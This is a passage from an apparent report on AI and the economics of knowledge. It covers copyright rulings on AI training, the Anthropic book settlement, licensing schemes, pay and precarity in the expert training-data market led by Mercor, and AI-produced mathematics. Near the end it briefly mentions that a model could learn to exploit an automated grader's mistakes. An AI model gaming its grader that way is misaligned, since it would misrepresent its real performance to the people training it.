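US copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not facts, ideas or methods. The analyst can stop a magazine from reprinting her report, but she can't stop it from printing the transformer figure, even though she spent three months finding it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), one publisher had copied listings from another's telephone directory, and the Supreme Court held that nobody can own facts merely by working hard to collect them. A chemist's published result is also free to use, and so is a forecaster's method, unless she can patent it.

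US law once came close to protecting lead time. During the First World War, the International News Service took the Associated Press's reports from bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and wired them to its own newspapers further west. In 1918 the Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop this while the news was fresh. Later judges narrowed the rule until little of it remained. In *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com*, three banks tried to stop a website from publishing their stock recommendations before their clients could act on them. The trial judge ordered the site to wait until at least half an hour after the market opened. An appeals court threw out the order in 2011, holding that federal copyright law barred the banks' claim. A chatbot that relays an analyst's figure and names her as the source does much the same as that website.

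She can also use contracts, but these generally bind only the people who sign them. A subscriber who passes her figure to the magazine breaks a contract that the magazine never signed. The European Union also grants a 15-year right to anyone who invests substantially in compiling a database, which might protect her full tables from wholesale copying but not her headline number.

The lawsuits against AI companies concern wording, such as the text of novels and news articles, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would leave much new knowledge unprotected.

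### Books and the flood of competing works

Judges consider four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. They have disagreed most about the last.

Anthropic bought printed books, often used ones, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

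The authors argued that Anthropic's models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also lead to competing books. He also refused to count the fees authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. Under his reasoning, a company can train on a novel for the price of a used copy, perhaps $10. The novelist gets none of that money and has no right to stop the sale.

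In *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a language model lets one person produce countless books with very little effort and teaching children does not. He thought these books could reduce human authors' sales even if none of them copied those authors' work. He expected little harm to Agatha Christie's sales, but feared that a future Christie might never get noticed or sell enough to keep writing.

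He still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence that this was happening to them. Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that readers often prefer AI imitations of an author's style would help a future plaintiff, though she would still need evidence of lost sales. Meta could not rebut her claim with the expert estimate that one book barely changes a model's performance, because that estimate measures the book's value to Meta rather than the sales she loses to Meta's product.

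The flood of competing books is harder to connect to any single book, since Meta's models could have produced just as many romances if any one romance novel had been left out of their training data. A class action, in which many authors sue together, would avoid this problem because, as Liang and Lu note, a group of works can be essential even if no single one is.

### A rival trained on Westlaw

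The only US appeals court to have ruled on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. It had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but its software needed to learn which passages answered which questions.

A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for this purpose. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, the writers based thousands of questions on headnotes from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law, with a link to the passage in the opinion where the judge makes it. The passages the writers labelled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw's editors had linked to.

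Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, upheld a ruling that Ross had unlawfully copied 2,243 headnotes. Ross's purpose was highly similar to Westlaw's, and Ross aimed to compete with it directly. Ross had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, the trial judge had found harm to both Westlaw's existing business and the potential market for licensing its content as training data. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count such lost training fees. Chhabria called the argument circular, since nobody can lose a fee for training unless the law already requires one.

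Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The doctrine matters here because Westlaw's guidelines tell editors generally to follow the court's own language. If a legal rule can be sensibly summarised in only two or three ways, whoever owns the summaries nearly owns the rule. But Ross could have paid lawyers to read the opinions and write their own questions. That would have cost more, and Ross saved the money by using work that Thomson Reuters had already paid its editors to do.

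Ross's system returned existing passages and generated no new text, a point the judges stressed, so a court could treat a chatbot differently. Copyright lawyers still expect other plaintiffs to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large AI cases are. The appeals court refused to rehear the case on 2 December 2026. Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

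### News, training and retrieval

In a case that could affect far more work, the New York Times and other publishers say that OpenAI infringed their copyright in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, and they were still waiting for a decision in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). US law normally sets a minimum award of $750 per infringed work, which would come to $8.1 billion if every article counted separately. The total could be much lower, because the law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work.

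The US government supports OpenAI's fair use defence. So does Joshua Gans, who uses an economic model to argue for free training combined with compensation for proven harm. Several briefs supporting OpenAI attack Chhabria's argument about a flooded market. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the publishers reply that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

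The Wikimedia Foundation has asked to file a brief that supports neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. If a court agreed, publishers could refuse to have their pages used in answers, which is where they most need that right, although OpenAI could still restate an article's facts in new words.

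### What the book settlement paid

Alsup's ruling on piracy left Anthropic facing a trial over damages, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small and the lawyers' share too large, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports. The settlement covers slightly more than 482,000 books, or about $3,100 per book. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

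By default, the settlement splits the money for most trade books equally between author and publisher. If lawyers' fees and expenses took a fifth of the money, each book would bring in about $2,490 and its author would get $1,245, about a week's income for someone who earns $60,000 a year. The amount is the same for every book, regardless of how well it sold or how much it added to the model.

Most of the seven million pirated files led to no payment. Some were duplicates, and the settlement excluded books that were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. An author could therefore lose her share because her publisher had registered her book late or not at all.

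The $3,100 per book is payment for piracy, not for training. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of more than $72 billion in damages. At $10 each, used copies of all 482,000 books would have cost it $4.8 million, about 0.3% of the settlement. The settlement also covers only past conduct, so it does not give authors a regular income.

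### Voluntary collective schemes

A collective licence gives an AI company permission from many rights holders at once and divides the payment among them by a formula. Music societies have long worked this way, since a radio station could not negotiate with every songwriter. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary whose formula would favour original work, but existing schemes use much simpler measures.

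The scheme that Yahoo joined as its first licensee in November 2026 pays according to how content is used and credited, so it rewards prominence. In an example that Deck quotes, the largest shares might come from products that display detailed election results and credit the Associated Press. If a chatbot checks the analyst's figure before advising a utility on a $10 million order, she may get one of the smallest payments, even though the advice depended on her figure.

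Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a technical standard that lets the owner of any website add licensing terms to robots.txt, a file that crawlers are supposed to read before they collect pages. The owner can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. A related non-profit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for its members as a group. More than 1,500 organisations had endorsed the standard when its final version came out in December 2025, but none of the leading AI companies had agreed to pay under it. Publishing a price does not oblige anyone to accept it, so RSL depends on courts or technical blocks to keep out crawlers that ignore the terms.

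The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including The New York Times (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). SPUR doesn't collect money, and members still negotiate their own licences. SPUR's first standard gives AI companies a way to record each time they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or display it, and to send those records to the publisher.

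Such records would let publishers check what they are owed if they are paid by use. They would also help publishers who sue. OpenAI has signed about 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). It therefore has some reason not to keep detailed records that publishers could use against it in court. A licence could require the records, but only from a company that wants a licence.

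### Compulsory payment in India and Europe

Governments can instead make payment compulsory. In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and no author could refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from their AI systems once they started selling them. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage. One central body would collect the money and pass it to societies for each kind of work, such as books or music. Creators outside those societies could register to receive a share. The government has not made the proposal law.

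In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows companies to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Some legal scholars want a right to payment alongside the opt-out or in place of it. In 2023, Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, proposed a levy on AI systems whose output competes with human literature and art. The money would go into collecting societies' social and cultural funds, which can spend it on grants for new work, so nobody would need to work out which author had influenced which output.

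The European Parliament called for fair payment in a non-binding resolution in March 2026. It also rejected letting AI companies train on everything for a flat fee. Many publishers would prefer to keep their right to refuse, because they hope to negotiate a better price than a regulator would set.

| Scheme | Who pays, and on what base | How the money is divided | Does original work earn more? | Status |
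|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective licence joined by Yahoo | AI products that take the licence; use of content affects the shares | By amount of use and by credit | Only if answers use it more or credit it | First licensee in November 2026 |
| RSL | AI companies that accept a site's terms; per crawl, per answer or by subscription | Each site sets terms, or the collective negotiates | If the owner can charge more | Final version published in December 2025 |
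| SPUR | Nobody pays through it | Members make their own deals | Depends on each deal | First standard released in October 2026 |
| India's mandatory licence | AI developers; a percentage of revenue | Through societies for each kind of work | Not automatically | Proposal |
| Senftleben's European levy | Providers of AI systems that compete with human work | Through social and cultural funds | If the funds choose to support it | Proposal |

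### Dividing a billion dollars

Even a large fund pays each person little when millions share it. Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year in a large market and the law makes them pay 1% of it, or $1 billion. Collection and administration take 10%, and publishers get half of the rest. Three million authors, including journalists, novelists, scientists and analysts, would share the remaining $450 million, an average of $150 each per year.

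| Rule for dividing $450 million | What authors receive in a year |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | $150 each |
| By use, if the top 1% of authors account for 40% of it, the next 9% for another 40% and everyone else for 20% | $6,000 each for the top 1%, $667 for the next 9% and $33 for the rest |
| By length, if authors have registered 100,000 words each on average | $15 for a 10,000-word report and $7,500 for a website with five million words |

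None of these rules comes close to covering the $60,000 that the analyst's report cost. Paying every author $60,000 would require a pool of $400 billion, four times the AI companies' assumed revenue. Doubling the royalty to 2% would raise an equal share to only $300.

An author in the top 1% might still use a $6,000 payment to spend an extra month on a book. But most of the money would be for works she had already finished, and her earnings from her next book would depend on how often chatbots used it. The payments would give an author with a rarely consulted speciality almost no additional reason to write.

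The same pool could support new work if part of it funded specific projects instead of being split among all authors. Setting aside 5% of the authors' share would yield $22.5 million, enough to fund 375 investigations at $60,000 each or to pay each author $7.50.

### Objections and replies

New AI companies may find it harder to pay than established ones. Nasscom, the main association of Indian technology companies, opposed the Indian proposal and compared its mandatory royalty to a tax on innovation. Supporters reply that a single licence spares a start-up hundreds of negotiations. At a 1% royalty, a company with $1 million in revenue would pay $10,000, perhaps half the legal cost of negotiating one contract.

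A royalty on revenue is owed regardless of profit. If a company keeps five cents of each dollar it earns, a 1% royalty takes a fifth of its profit, and a company that is losing money still has to pay. A developer that gives its model away might owe nothing, even if the model was trained on as many books as a paid one. Governments could exempt revenue below some threshold to protect small companies, but to cover free models they would have to base the royalty on something other than revenue.

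A compulsory licence also takes away a copyright owner's right to refuse to license its work to a direct competitor. Had a 1% licence applied to Ross when it had, say, $2 million in annual revenue, Ross would have owed $20,000, divided among everyone whose work it used. Thomson Reuters would have received at most that sum for helping to train a substitute for Westlaw. By Jones and Tonetti's reasoning, the public might still have gained from the extra competition, but Thomson Reuters would have had less reason to pay editors to summarise the next year's opinions. A law could exempt works that the AI product is meant to replace, but to decide which works those are, courts would have to return to the question of market harm.

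Paying for volume encourages people to produce more text, and AI makes text almost free to produce. Under the rule in the table, someone who generated a hundred million words with a model and registered them as his own would collect $150,000, or slightly less because his words would lower the rate per word. A scheme could accept only human work and cap each author's share, but it would have to check millions of claims, and nobody can reliably tell edited AI text from human writing. Paying for use is safer because most padding would attract no readers. AI companies would also have good reason not to retrieve worthless pages if they paid for each retrieval.

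Weak attribution is the hardest of these problems to solve. A company can record which pages its software retrieves, and an auditor can check a sample. But the company cannot trace most answers that draw on training to particular works, so a collecting society would have to base payments on a substitute such as sales or library loans. Music societies have long accepted similar approximations, and songwriters may well prefer a rough payment to none. The approximation does more harm to people who produce new facts, because sales and loans favour popular works. Retrieval records can also miss these people, since the page the software read may belong to the magazine that reported a fact instead of the analyst who found it.

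A scheme could require publishers to name the sources of their facts and pass on part of the fee to them. The magazine would have a financial reason not to name the analyst, and she would have to prove that it had not made its own forty calls. Grants avoid this dispute because a fund can pay for her investigation before anyone has copied it. But the fund would have to choose among thousands of proposals, and like Arrow's sponsors it would probably judge them by past work, which would disadvantage an analyst with no record.

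## What AI companies pay experts for new data

Licence fees and royalties mostly pay for work that already exists. AI companies also pay lawyers, doctors, engineers and screenwriters, usually by the hour, to write new examples, grades and marking criteria for post-training. People outside the companies that buy this data rarely see it. The experts are paid before any model learns from their work, so free copying cannot reduce what they have already earned.

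### How an expert builds a task

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a Verge investigation based on interviews with more than 30 workers, explains why AI companies started buying so much of this data. Models had become good at programming through trial and error, because a computer can check whether code works. There was no similar automatic check for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies now pay professionals to write tests for such work.

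Suppose one of these companies wants its model to advise utilities on buying equipment, and hires the transformer analyst through a data vendor. She writes a realistic request from a utility that has quotes from four manufacturers and asks which to accept. She attaches the quotes and some emails. Then she tries the problem on the current model, because the model would learn little from a problem it already solves. Once she has a problem the model gets wrong, she writes the answer she would give a client, along with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking other answers.

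| What a good answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Notices that one manufacturer has missed its last three delivery dates | 4 |
| Rejects the cheapest quote because it leaves out transport | 2 |
| Allows time for testing before the transformer enters service | 2 |
| Recommends one manufacturer and gives reasons | 2 |

A second expert reviews the task and returns it if a criterion is unclear. The AI company then runs the model on the task several times, and an expert or another model scores each attempt against the rubric. In one common training method, a program compares each score with the average. If four attempts score 8, 6, 4 and 2, the average is 5, so the program adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the first two more likely and answers like the last two less likely. After enough of these tasks, the model should check delivery records without a reminder. The company can also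 train the model to imitate the analyst's answer.

The tasks vary widely. *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* (Palazzolo) reports that OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs to summarise laboratory methods for measuring how genetic variants affect gene expression. The Chinese profile *Inside Mercor* (Zhou, 2026) describes fault-finding tasks that the data vendor Mercor built with the AI company Cognition. For each task, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal computer logs and hid among them 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of the fault. They also supplied chat records, monitoring software and a working repair.

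Dzieza describes projects in which teams of professionals role-played a fictional company and produced a hundred or more of its documents, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. In one case, the company was a mining firm considering whether to build data centres. Other experts then wrote problems set in that company for a model to solve.

### Why the buyer pays and the expert earns a single fee

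The analyst struggled to sell her transformer figure because anyone could repeat it. An AI company can prevent that with a rubric by keeping it on its own servers. The workers' contracts forbid them to describe their projects except in general terms, and many never learn which company they are working for. Mercor promises AI companies that they can keep control of their data. A competitor that wants the same training material has to hire its own experts. It could instead try distillation, training its model on the better model's outputs, but it would have to wait for that model to come out.

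Hourly pay also reduces Arrow's problem that buyers cannot judge information until they have it. The AI company hires someone with a suitable degree by the hour, checks the first few tasks, and stops if the work is poor.

An expert paid by the hour stops earning when she stops working. If her rubric improves a model that earns a billion dollars, she gets no more than if it had been useless. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report about Laura Kittel, an academic who read Mercor's contract as granting royalty-free rights to her existing and future papers. When she asked to change it, the company's AI assistant told her she couldn't. Mercor says the contract covers a worker's own writing or code only if the worker chooses to use it.

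A vendor can sometimes sell the same work more than once. In *Off-the-shelf data*, Mercor offers more than 50,000 finished tasks for licensing and promotes them as datasets that the top AI labs already use. An expert who spent six hours on a task at $80 an hour would earn $480. If Mercor then licensed that task to five companies at $300 each, it would collect $1,500. Mercor does not advertise any further payment to experts.

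An expert can sell more hours for as long as models lack something she knows, but the fee covers the time she spends writing tasks, not the years it took to acquire the knowledge. A vendor would pay the analyst for her sense of which sales managers to believe, because she already has it. It would have much less reason to pay for forty phone calls about this month's waiting time, which could be out of date before the next model's release. Payments for expert data therefore fund the transfer of existing expertise far more than the discovery of new facts, and somebody else still has to train the next generation of lawyers and analysts.

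### Mercor and its competitors

Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring service that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with American technology companies. In early 2024, Scale AI, then the best-known supplier of training data, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?* Zhou reports that some of those engineers complained about pay and management at Scale, and that Mercor began selling to AI companies directly.

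Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), which summarised The Information's report. On 10 November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025.

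Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, so one vendor's contractors earned about four times as much in six months as News Corp's two AI licences could bring in over a year. The money went directly to the people who did the work, although it was split among tens of thousands of them.

Mercor is keeping more of what its clients pay. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Zhidongxi reports that Mercor expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030, when direct costs would be $44 of every $100 clients spend, down from about $73 in 2025. Mercor could reach that margin by selling more software and ready-made data rather than cutting hourly rates, but experts would still receive a smaller share of what clients pay.

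Its competitors recruit in different ways. Scale AI built its business on hundreds of thousands of people who labelled data for self-driving cars and online shops, and now claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, current or former McKinsey principals and platinum-selling musicians. Handshake ran a job site for students and recent graduates, then entered the data business in 2025. Dzieza notes that postings on the site had fallen by more than 16% in the year to August 2025, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Handshake could therefore offer AI companies many educated people who were having trouble finding other work.

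A large expert network may provide a living for only a small share of its members. Mercor's network has more than five million experts, according to Foody, but only about 30,000 of them (0.6%) work in a given week.

### Hourly rates

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 listings on 49 platforms. The site is a job board that also finds experts for AI companies, so it benefits from making the work look attractive. Rates in individual listings vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that rate for civil rights attorneys. A year earlier, Surge AI was offering some business leaders up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

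Rarity alone does not explain the differences in pay. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* lists a Mercor job for people who can interpret surveys for mineral deposits. They are far rarer than lawyers, but the job pays less than a quarter of the top rate for civil rights attorneys. Vendors probably have to match what each expert could earn elsewhere, and AI companies may expect more revenue from legal work than from prospecting. Outside earnings do not explain the rate for poets, since poetry hardly ever pays by the hour. Mercor pays them $150 an hour, a rate that Foody discusses in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

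| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists (Surge AI) | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Poets (Mercor) | $150 | Conversations with Tyler |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Mineral exploration geophysicists (Mercor) | $80–90 | AITraining.jobs |
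| Bilingual specialists in Chinese law (Mercor) | $70–80 | Zhou |
| Copywriters (recruited for Mercor) | From $45 | Dzieza |
| People who tag Instagram videos (Mercor) | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |

Rates for similar work also differ between platforms. Prolific offers lawyers up to $150. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* groups law, medicine and finance together and gives a median rate of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, the lowest-paying platform. Part of that gap must come from the mix of jobs, because the category covers anything from a surgeon's opinion to routine bookkeeping.

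Advertised rates also leave out the number of hours. The Chinese-law listing asked for at least 20 hours a week for about two months, after two AI interviews and a paid trial. An expert working 20 hours a week at $75 an hour would earn about $13,000 if the project ran to the end.

### Average weekly pay

Mercor's revenue gives a rough idea of its contractors' average earnings. If they received $409 million over 26 weeks, that is $15.7 million a week, or about $525 for each of 30,000 people. At that rate, the analyst would need more than two years to earn the $60,000 that her report cost.

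Mercor's own payment figures give a similar result. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) reported in May that the company was paying over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors, an average of about $467 each per week.

Both averages are rough, because the company gives 30,000 as a minimum and the contractors it counts change from week to week. Revenue also rose quickly during the half-year, reaching an annual rate of $2 billion in June, according to Zhidongxi. That would mean $25.6 million a week for contractors, or $855 each if there were still only 30,000, but Mercor had probably taken on more people by then.

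An average doesn't describe a typical contractor either. If nine people earn $200 in a week and a tenth person earns $3,450, their average is $525. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour as another contractor did in a week. The average also leaves out hours worked. A contractor could earn $525 by working ten and a half hours at $50 an hour or almost 33 hours at $16. Many people also work for several platforms, so Mercor's payments may be only part of their income from training AI.

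### Projects that stop without notice

In Dzieza's investigation, a worker he calls Katya had lost much of her marketing work to AI. She came to Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting that paid from $45 an hour. She joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and she enjoyed the work. Two days later the project paused, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment. A later project paid $8 an hour less for harder tasks that had to be done in the same amount of time.

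In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same job for $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Workers told Dzieza that managers had promised work until the end of the year. According to Zhou, a Mercor spokesperson disputed the press coverage, and Foody later said recruitment materials had described the project as temporary.

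Much of the instability comes from how AI companies develop models. A company finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch of chemistry tasks. It then stops the work while it trains on them and tests the result. Next it may want more of the same tasks, only organic chemistry tasks, or something else. Vendors often don't know which it will be, so they keep more experts available than they need. This costs them little, because contractors earn nothing while they wait.

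A high hourly rate can produce a modest income when work is irregular. Someone who works 30 hours a week at $80 an hour earns $2,400, but if she has work in only two weeks out of eight, she averages $600 a week. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

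Time limits can further reduce what experts earn per hour. Mercor uses software that monitors contractors' computers, and one writer told Dzieza that he turned it off and worked unpaid to avoid exceeding the time target for a task. The pressure can also harm the data. A retail specialist whose target fell from eight hours to three and a half began asking chatbots to write her problems, which vendors forbid. An AI company that buys those problems as human expertise is partly paying for a rival chatbot's output.

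Secrecy makes it hard for experts to bargain. A lawyer normally gets better work by telling clients what she has done, but a contractor can't name her client or show anyone her best rubric. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that "this silence is like their pricing power". The plaintiffs in three class actions filed against Mercor over about six months argue that it controls contractors so closely that they are legally employees. If the plaintiffs win, vendors might have to pay for overtime and breaks. Mercor says many complaints come from people who expected its project-by-project work to be a permanent job.

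Dzieza did not choose his interviewees at random, and people with grievances may be more willing to speak to a journalist. He also found a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month. Futurism cites a study in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, but the study covers data workers in general, not only the experts at the upper end of the market.

### Whether demand will last

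Vendors argue that better models will need more experts. According to Foody, demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, and every job will need its own AI agents. To show how much remains to be done, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public AI tests to American occupations and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions.

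Mercor sells such tests, so it benefits if companies believe they need more of them. A model can be good at a job that no public test covers, and the map leaves out the private tasks that AI companies have already bought. Mercor's revenue is better evidence of demand, because companies have spent the money. Prolific has also shifted towards specialists, who now make up 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS. But these figures describe demand in 2026, and a company may not hire chemists again once it has learned what it needs from them.

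Dzieza describes a linguist who had been writing rubrics for a year. In late 2025, he found it harder to invent questions that the models got wrong. The models could find the right papers even when he asked about obscure theories and Indigenous languages. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. Everyone else on the project had the same difficulty, and the project ended. Five months later he was still out of work, because the vendors were looking for doctors, teachers and human-resources managers.

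His case shows how better models can raise the cost of expert data until nobody wants to buy it. If he worked 40 hours a week at $50 an hour, a rubric cost about $570 when he wrote three and a half a week and $2,000 when he wrote one. The AI company would keep buying only if correcting the few remaining mistakes were worth that much. It might be in medicine or law, where a single error can cost millions, but probably not in historical linguistics.

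Pay for common skills seems to be under more pressure. A woman who has done recording and movement jobs for AI companies since 2019 told Gazetteer SF that the going rate had fallen to around $25 an hour, about the same as staging homes for sale. The Instagram project paid 24% less after it restarted. Pay may have fallen because models master ordinary skills first, or because vendors undercut one another for contracts and pass the cuts on to workers, who face a crowded job market. Rates for different jobs at different times aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

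Simulated training environments could reduce the expert hours that each improvement takes. An environment is a working copy of office software, such as an accounting system with invented customers. The model practises inside it, and a program checks the outcome, for example whether the model paid the right invoice. Mercor agreed in July 2026 to buy Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

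If an expert spends 40 hours at $100 an hour designing an environment and its checks, the work costs $4,000, or four cents per attempt if a model makes 100,000 attempts. Paying the expert to spend ten minutes marking each attempt by hand would cost about $16.70 per attempt, or $1.67 million in total. The AI company still needs someone who knows what correct accounts look like, but for one week instead of eight years. Cheaper training may also lead companies to cover many more occupations, which is how vendors hope to keep growing. Foody expects knowledge workers to move from doing repetitive analysis to building such environments.

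Automated grading has a similar effect in fields where no program can check the outcome. Zhou reports that Mercor told Time magazine that AI graders using experts' rubrics agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on one of its tests. Mercor chose both the test and the measure, and a model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes in the remaining 11%. Even so, a company that trusts the grader for most answers can reserve its experts for disputed ones. Zhidongxi notes that Mercor still considers human experts irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law, where it can also charge the most.

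The market also depends on few buyers. According to Dzieza, about half a dozen AI companies buy expert data in bulk, under contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Hornstein, in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, calls this concentration a risk to Mercor's business. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. A large vendor can survive losing one customer, but the contractors on that customer's projects may lose all their work at once. Buyers this large can also hold down pay, as in the theory of monopsony, even though experts can choose among dozens of platforms.

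More buyers would help. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. It has told investors that other businesses will bring in most of its revenue by 2030, when it expects total revenue of almost $69 billion, Zhou reports. That is more than 34 times its annualised revenue in June 2026. If experts received all the revenue left after the 56% margin, they would share about $30 billion a year. Mercor made the forecast while raising money, and the forecast depends on thousands of companies paying for customised models that they may not need.

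Demand will probably last longest for experts whose subjects keep changing. A tax lawyer has something new to sell whenever a legislature changes the tax rules, whereas Latin grammar stays the same. But an AI company needs only enough tasks to teach its model the new rules, which a handful of tax lawyers can supply.

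## AI systems as producers of new knowledge

Most of the economic models described earlier assume that new knowledge comes from people, and most hopes that AI companies will keep paying for it depend on the same assumption. By late 2026, AI systems were producing some new knowledge themselves, most visibly in fields where the source material is already public. When tax rules change, for example, an AI system might work out the consequences as well as a tax lawyer could.

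### Mathematics

Proving a theorem requires no laboratory or private records. In early September 2026, AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes the alarm that followed. A week later, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a joint statement by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself.

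The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce a solution before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

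If the medallists are right, people still have something valuable to add after the answer is known. It is less clear who would pay for it. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes a crowd-sourced online project in which mathematicians revise OpenAI's proofs by adding missing citations and clarifying arguments. This makes the results more useful to everyone, including OpenAI. Torres also mentions a $15 million programme at the Simons Foundation, co-funded by Anthropic and OpenAI, which supports workshops on standards and gives researchers access to AI tools.

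Other mathematicians think the medallists are defending an idea of mathematics that won't last. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be more public mathematical knowledge, whoever discovers it. He admits he and his colleagues fear for their jobs, but thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research.

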